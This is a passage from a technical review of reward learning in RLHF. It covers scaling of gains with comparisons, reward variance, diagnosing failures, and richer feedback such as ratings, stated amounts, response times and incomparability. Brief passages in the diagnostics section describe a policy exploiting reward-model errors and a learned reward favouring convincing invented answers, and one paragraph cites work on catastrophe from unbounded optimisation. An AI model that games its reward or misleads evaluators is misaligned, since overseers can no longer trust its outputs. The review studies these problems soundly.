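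The peak followed $a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. When the labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which flipped 33.6% of them, the formula still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller reward models. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most of these tests, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The evidence is therefore stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ in particular.

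The returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55. If the trend continued, another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

A simple model explains the shape. The highest of $n$ independent draws from a bell curve grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and comparisons can help find a good response only among the responses they cover. Aouad and colleagues prove that, if true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the improvement is at most

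$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to any one prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training, but didn't train policies or collect human labels. Reinforcement learning may find responses that don't appear among 8,192 samples, so its peak could follow a different trend.

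*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a highly capable agent that knows its environment and optimises a fixed reward, based only on outcomes, almost without limit. Under the paper's conditions, almost any such reward leads to results far worse than an untrained agent would produce, unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so providing that information takes at least as many comparisons as bits. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids these bad results and still produces valuable ones.

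### When an accurate reward trains slowly

A reward model can also fail by scoring answers too similarly, which slows the policy's learning. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but without a KL penalty, gradient training takes 50 times as long with the second model because the speed of learning is proportional to the gap between the two scores.

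Multiplying the scores by 50 would solve this problem. The problem is harder to solve when the reward model uses most of its range of scores on responses the policy rarely gives, such as gibberish, and assigns nearly equal scores to the likely responses, which drive training. The scores then still look well spread on a general test.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

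$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The theorem covers both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The paper also proves a result for policies that learn each response's probability separately. Training them with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training them with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but scores one excellent response much higher than the rest.

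To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model as the ground truth and trained five others on its preferences. They also made a version of the ground truth that kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. The table shows four of these seven reward models.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
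|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's own responses | 66% | 0.63 |
| Learned only from other models' responses | 59% | 0.31 |
| Ground truth | 100% | 0.26 |
| Ground truth with smaller gaps | 100% | 0.11 |

Training on the version with smaller gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the ground truth. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

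The negative correlation comes from only a few reward models, including a perfectly accurate one with low variance that Razin and colleagues added deliberately, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, the learned rewards also stopped helping sooner and could start to make the policy worse.

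High variance can also come from errors. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in learned reward, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise as much. The best reward model also depended on the policy being trained. Developers therefore can't tell from a general accuracy score which reward model will train their policy best.

### Telling the failures apart

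A trained policy may perform poorly because of missing information, too little data, a reward error that the policy exploits, or a flat objective. These causes need different remedies, and a developer can usually tell them apart with a few checks.

| Failure | What it looks like in training | Useful check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Training looks normal, and evaluators may approve of the results | Reward models that fit the comparisons equally well still favour different policies after the developer adds more data, or independent evidence contradicts the evaluators | A different kind of evidence |
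| Too little data | The reward model predicts new comparisons poorly, and results vary from one sample of data to another | Predictions improve when the developer trains on all the data instead of half | More comparisons, especially of neglected responses |
| Exploited error | Learned reward rises while fresh judgements level off or get worse | The reward model is less accurate on the latest policy's responses than on the original ones | Earlier stopping, a stronger penalty or fresh comparisons |
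| Flat objective | Learned reward and KL divergence barely rise from the start | Scores for different responses to the same prompt are nearly equal | A reward model that separates likely responses more clearly |

Best-of-N sampling is another way to test for a flat objective. It uses only the order of the scores, so it works even when the gaps between them are small. If choosing the best of 16 responses clearly improves quality but reinforcement learning hardly changes the policy, the reward model probably ranks responses well but scores them too close together.

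A strong KL penalty can produce similar symptoms. With a reward gap of 0.02 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the penalty gives the better of two answers that started out equally likely only 55% of the time. Training that reached this policy would have converged, even though the policy changed little. If the learned reward rises further when the penalty is weakened, the penalty was limiting how far the policy moved.

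Developers can also look for exploitable errors before training. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used covariance to predict how a policy would respond to a changed reward model. If the change gives responses with more headings a larger increase in reward than other responses to the same prompt, the policy should learn to use more headings. They altered how strongly reward models favoured features such as headings, lists and closing summaries, and made their forecasts before carrying out 54 training runs. They left out two of the altered reward models because response length ran out of control. For the other six, 20 changes had the same predicted direction for every starting policy, and the forecasts got all 20 directions right. The forecasts also explained 82% of the variation in the main features.

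A similar calculation predicted which alterations would most increase the gap between learned and gold reward over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the order had reversed. As in the opening example, covariances change as the policy changes, so developers need to repeat the check during training.

A learned reward can overrate invented answers for different reasons. Fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers should correct the error if evaluators recognise the inventions, but will reinforce it if evaluators find them convincing. In the second case, the learned reward, its accuracy on new comparisons and the evaluators' approval can all rise, and the developer will discover the problem only by checking the facts.

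## Do ratings and other richer judgements supply what comparisons lack?

A developer who needs to know how much better one response is than another could ask people for a number, such as a rating from one to five stars. Ratings can show that two responses are both bad, which a choice between them can't. But the stars are only ordered categories, and the steps between them may differ in size. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, a five-star response isn't necessarily five times as good as a one-star response.

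In the earlier maths example, strategy A solves two problems neatly and fails the third, while strategy C solves all three at greater length. A rater might give A 5, 5 and 1 stars, and C 4 stars each time. C's average is higher, at 4 against 3.67. Averaging the stars assumes equal steps between ratings, so if one star is worth 0 and five stars are worth 1, four stars are worth 0.75. On that scale A's average value is 2/3, and C is better only if four stars are worth more than that. If raters take off a star for a fault that lowers an answer's value by 0.4, four stars are worth 0.6 and A is better.

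Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, do not assume that rating categories are equally spaced. Their method, R4, takes one trajectory from each category, ranks them by predicted return and adjusts the reward model until the ranks match the ratings. They prove that, if raters make no errors, the solutions are exactly the reward functions that give every higher-rated trajectory a higher return than every lower-rated one. Ratings used this way therefore supply only ordinal information, which does not determine whether a gamble is better than a sure outcome.

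### Raters with different standards

Suppose a strict rater would give 2 stars to response X and 3 to response Y, while a lenient rater would give them 4 and 5. Both prefer Y. But if the lenient rater sees only X and the strict rater sees only Y, X gets the higher rating. Comparisons avoid this problem because each person applies the same standard to both responses. A developer can rescale the scores so that every rater has the same average and spread, but this assumes that the raters saw responses of similar quality.

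One person's standards can also change. A robot's clumsy walk may earn 4 stars early in training and 2 stars later, once the rater has seen better ones. R4 lets raters add or merge categories as training progresses. Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate robot behaviour, with 100 ratings per task. The participants could choose how many categories to use and settled on between 4 and 12, and some put only one trajectory in a category. They reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a seven-point scale.

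If raters' standards are stable, ratings can be much more efficient than comparisons. Someone who gives 100 responses five different ratings, 20 responses to each, orders 4,000 pairs, compared with only 50 if they read the same responses as 50 separate pairs. Comparisons are more useful when responses are close in quality. If a trained policy produces answers that all get four stars, the ratings don't show which is best.

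### Do ratings train better reward models?

In simulations, ratings do at least as well as comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4, which learns from ratings, against three methods that learn from comparisons, on six simulated robot tasks. Each method received the same number of judgements, although a comparison requires looking at two trajectories. R4 learned significantly faster than all three other methods on three tasks and reached significantly higher final returns on four. Their study with people compared R4 only with another rating method, so it doesn't show whether people's ratings are better than their comparisons.

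*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) simulated ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons and four other kinds of feedback in ten environments. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, but the best results generally came from scores for groups of similar situations, not from ratings of trajectories. Adding noise made the rewards learned from both ratings and comparisons noticeably less accurate.

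Both sets of simulations favoured ratings. The artificial raters calculated each rating from the true return, so they all applied the same standard. Metz and colleagues also divided the returns into ten equal ranges, which made the steps between ratings equal.

Evidence from people's judgements of chatbots is mixed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added human comparisons to a dataset that already had human ratings of the same responses, so that researchers could test the two kinds of label fairly against each other. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used both sets of labels to train reward models from many language models. Those trained to predict ratings beat Bradley–Terry models, which learn from comparisons, by a large margin, though earlier work had found similar performance with models of about 70 billion parameters. The two sets of labels also weren't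 perfectly matched, because the comparison data left out pairs that people couldn't tell apart.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's study of more than 25,000 pairs of responses used money as a common unit for people's judgements. Five labellers stated the most they would pay to get the better response. The amount was 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures, but 0.13 for a slightly more informative definition of "nuclear family". Labellers reported informally that stating an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

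If $w$ is the stated amount for replacing response $y$ with $y'$, training minimises

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

This approach replaces the link function with the assumption that amounts equal reward gaps on average, in the same unit for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer with enough accurate amounts can always find the most preferred model.

The 55.92% lower error in predicting amounts, mentioned earlier, comes from a test that favours training on amounts, so results on other tests are more informative. Whitfill and Slocum trained the same 7-billion-parameter model both ways:

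| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 56.7% | 56.4% |

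The model trained on amounts got about as many pairs right, but did better on important ones and worse on style, as we would expect if amounts help training focus on what matters. The evidence is fairly weak, because most of the differences are small and Whitfill and Slocum didn't test them for significance. The results also depended heavily on the KL penalty. With a tenth of the penalty, the scores in the first row were 50% and 65%, and with 2.5 times the penalty, both were 34%.

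They found a larger benefit in a simulation where a reward model supplied the true gaps. Training on those gaps produced a 50% higher average reward than DPO and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. But the simulated gaps contained no errors, so gaps estimated by people would probably help less.

### Does money measure importance?

The method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same. This is a reasonable approximation for one person and small amounts, but rich people can usually pay more than poor people for the same benefit. In the Pell Grant example, the students who most need the information have the least money to spend on it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which makes the scales comparable but also removes any real difference in how strongly labellers care. That loss matters less for Whitfill and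 Slocum, who want to learn a single developer's preferences.

How much someone would pay for a response also depends on who benefits from it. A fraudster might pay a lot for a chatbot's help and nothing for a refusal, even though the refusal is better for everyone else. Labellers therefore need to know whose interests to consider when they set a price. For some of the labels in the dataset, they don't use money and instead value each improvement relative to a reference improvement, which is set to 1. This removes the effect of wealth, but labellers must keep the reference in mind, and their standards may still drift.

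The labellers never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing evidence that people state broadly similar amounts with and without real payments. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor does no harm, but exaggerating the value of some kinds of improvement more than others would distort training. For example, labellers might overstate the value of safety because they can seem responsible without paying for it. The labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which could have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

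A developer can check whether the amounts are consistent. If someone would pay $2 to replace A with B and $3 to replace B with C, they should be willing to pay $5 to replace A with C. If they aren't, the amounts don't measure a single reward, though amounts that pass this test could still be insincere.

### How many questions about value are enough?

Asking for the value of every response would be expensive, but a developer who already has rankings needs far fewer answers. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, study elections in which voters have ranked $m$ alternatives and can also answer questions about how much they value them. Rankings alone can lead to a distortion that grows with $m$. If each voter also answers a number of questions proportional to $(\log m)^2$, the distortion stays below a constant. The method works like this:

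1. Ask the voter how much their favourite alternative is worth.
2. Find the last alternative in their ranking that is worth at least half as much. A binary search does this quickly, because each answer halves the part of the ranking left to check. Repeat for a quarter, an eighth and so on, down to about $1/m$.
3. Treat all the alternatives between two cut-offs as if they were worth the lower one, and choose the alternative with the highest total.

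Each search takes about $\log_2 m$ questions, and there are about $\log_2 m$ cut-offs. The estimates are too low by at most a factor of about two, except for alternatives worth so little that they hardly affect the result. With $k$ cut-offs, the distortion is at most $2m^{1/(k+1)}$.

The savings are large only when there are many alternatives. A simpler method asks each voter to value only their top $\lambda$ alternatives, and its distortion is at most $1+(m-1)/\lambda$. The table compares the two guarantees for the same number of questions.

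| Alternatives | Questions per voter | Maximum distortion with searches | Maximum distortion when valuing only the top alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 63 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 3.7 | 10.9 |

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, apply this result to language models, treating prompts as the voters and the model's capabilities as the alternatives. They conclude that even a small amount of cardinal data can supply the information that rankings lack. But the number of questions is per voter, which here must mean per prompt. With 100 capabilities and a million prompts, the method would need about 50 million answers. A reward model might need far fewer if it could generalize from one prompt to similar ones, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

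The answers don't have to be exact. If each is within a constant factor of the truth, the distortion still stays below a constant, though a larger one. Amanatidis and colleagues also show that voters can answer yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether one alternative is worth at least twice as much as another. That version assumes that each voter's values add up to the same total. For a language model, this means that every prompt has the same total value, which is false if some prompts are about medical emergencies and others about punctuation, and ratios within a prompt don't measure that difference in importance.

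Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that the number of questions per voter must grow at least as fast as $\log m$ to keep worst-case distortion below a constant. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that this many would be enough. But when every value is 0 or 1 and drawn at random, Caragiannis and Fehrs need only one question per voter to keep average distortion below a constant. This holds even in their example where values of 1 are very rare and every method based only on rankings does badly.

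### Choices between gambles

Besides measuring gaps within a task, gambles can put improvements to different prompts on the same scale. Suppose someone is indifferent between fixing a style problem for certain and having a 1% chance of fixing a medical error. If they maximise expected value, they value the medical fix 100 times as much.

Here, an assumption called independence replaces the link function. If someone prefers X to Y, they should also prefer a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y when the other 90% is the same in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum show that independence, together with the other standard axioms of rational choice, implies that preferences over models follow an expected reward summed over prompts. But small mistakes about probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred values. Someone who treats a 1% chance of the medical fix as if it were 5% would be indifferent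 when the fix is worth only 20 times as much as the alternative, and the developer would infer that it is worth 100 times as much. Whitfill and Slocum suggest testing gambles on language models but didn't do so.

### What response times add

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain why people decide faster when one option is much better. In this model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the person then decides. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which a running total starts at 0 and moves randomly, with an average speed equal to the reward gap. The person chooses one response if the total reaches ½ and the other if it reaches −½. If we ignore the decision times, the choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

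The average speed is the average final total divided by the average time:

$$r(y_1)-r(y_0)=\frac{\text{average final total}}{\text{average response time}}$$

If everyone chooses A over B, the average final total is ½. Dividing that by an average time of 0.05, in the model's units, gives a gap of 10. The table adds response times to the earlier calculation of how many answers are needed to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.1, assuming the model is exactly right.

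| True gap | Using choices alone | Using choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 510 | 430 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 2,000 |

Response times can also help when people disagree. In the earlier example of an intense minority and a mild majority, single anonymous answers looked the same in both worlds. Under the drift-diffusion model, votes for A would take about half as long as votes for B in World 1, and about twice as long in World 2. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) develops this approach for labellers whose preferences differ.

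Using response times replaces the link function with the assumption that the reward gap sets how fast evidence builds up and that everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide. If cautious people needed more evidence, they would seem to have weaker preferences than hasty people. For chatbots, reading time is probably a bigger problem. If choosing between equally good responses takes 2.5 seconds, the model predicts 1 second for a reward gap of 5 and 0.5 seconds for a gap of 10. Reading two 200-word answers takes more than a minute, so small differences in reading speed could easily hide the half-second difference between those two gaps.

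*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a training method in which small errors in modelling response times don't bias the learned reward. Like other methods that use them, it can't correct for flaws that evaluators overlook.

### Rankings and graded choices

Ranking several outputs at once can save time, but it gives the same kind of information as comparing them in pairs. Zhao and colleagues' limits apply to rankings of any length. To infer from rankings how much better one output is than another, a developer still needs a model of how people make mistakes, such as Plackett–Luce, which plays the same role as the link function.

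*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a test in which ten experts each spent 21 minutes comparing robot behaviours in groups and 21 minutes comparing them in pairs, using a different tool for each. The group tool led to an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the pair tool, and produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would still win at least seven sessions 17% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

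Graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" add information because they show which gaps are larger. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on graded answers produced better rewards than training on plain choices. Graded answers work only if "much better" means about the same gap on every prompt. "Equally good" adds similar information if people use it whenever the gap is below some fixed size.

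### When people cannot compare

Two driving styles might be equally good because they are equally fast and safe, or impossible to compare because one is much faster and the other much safer. Someone forced to choose might pick each style half the time in either case. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer "equally good" or "cannot compare" instead of choosing a winner.

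They replace the link function with a larger model of choice. For two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first option's advantages on each. The four answers get these scores:

- First is better: $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$
- Second is better: $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$
- Equally good: $\alpha$
- Cannot compare: $\gamma\,|\delta_1-\delta_2|/\sqrt2+\beta$

The probability of each answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily people give the last two answers, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive they are to conflict. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the model predicts:

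| Advantage in speed and safety | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | Under 1% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |

A Bradley–Terry model of the total advantage would predict a 50% win rate in both of the last two rows.

Drago and colleagues assume that each objective is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons are varied enough. They prove that unlimited answers then always determine the total across objectives, up to the usual constant. With two objectives, the answers also determine how the objectives conflict, but not which objective is which or how large the conflict is relative to the total. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. The developer must also know the number of objectives in advance.

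Training also becomes harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no reasonable model of these four answers can guarantee a convex loss, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best fit. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term that is proportional to how often people answer "cannot compare" and doesn't shrink with more data.
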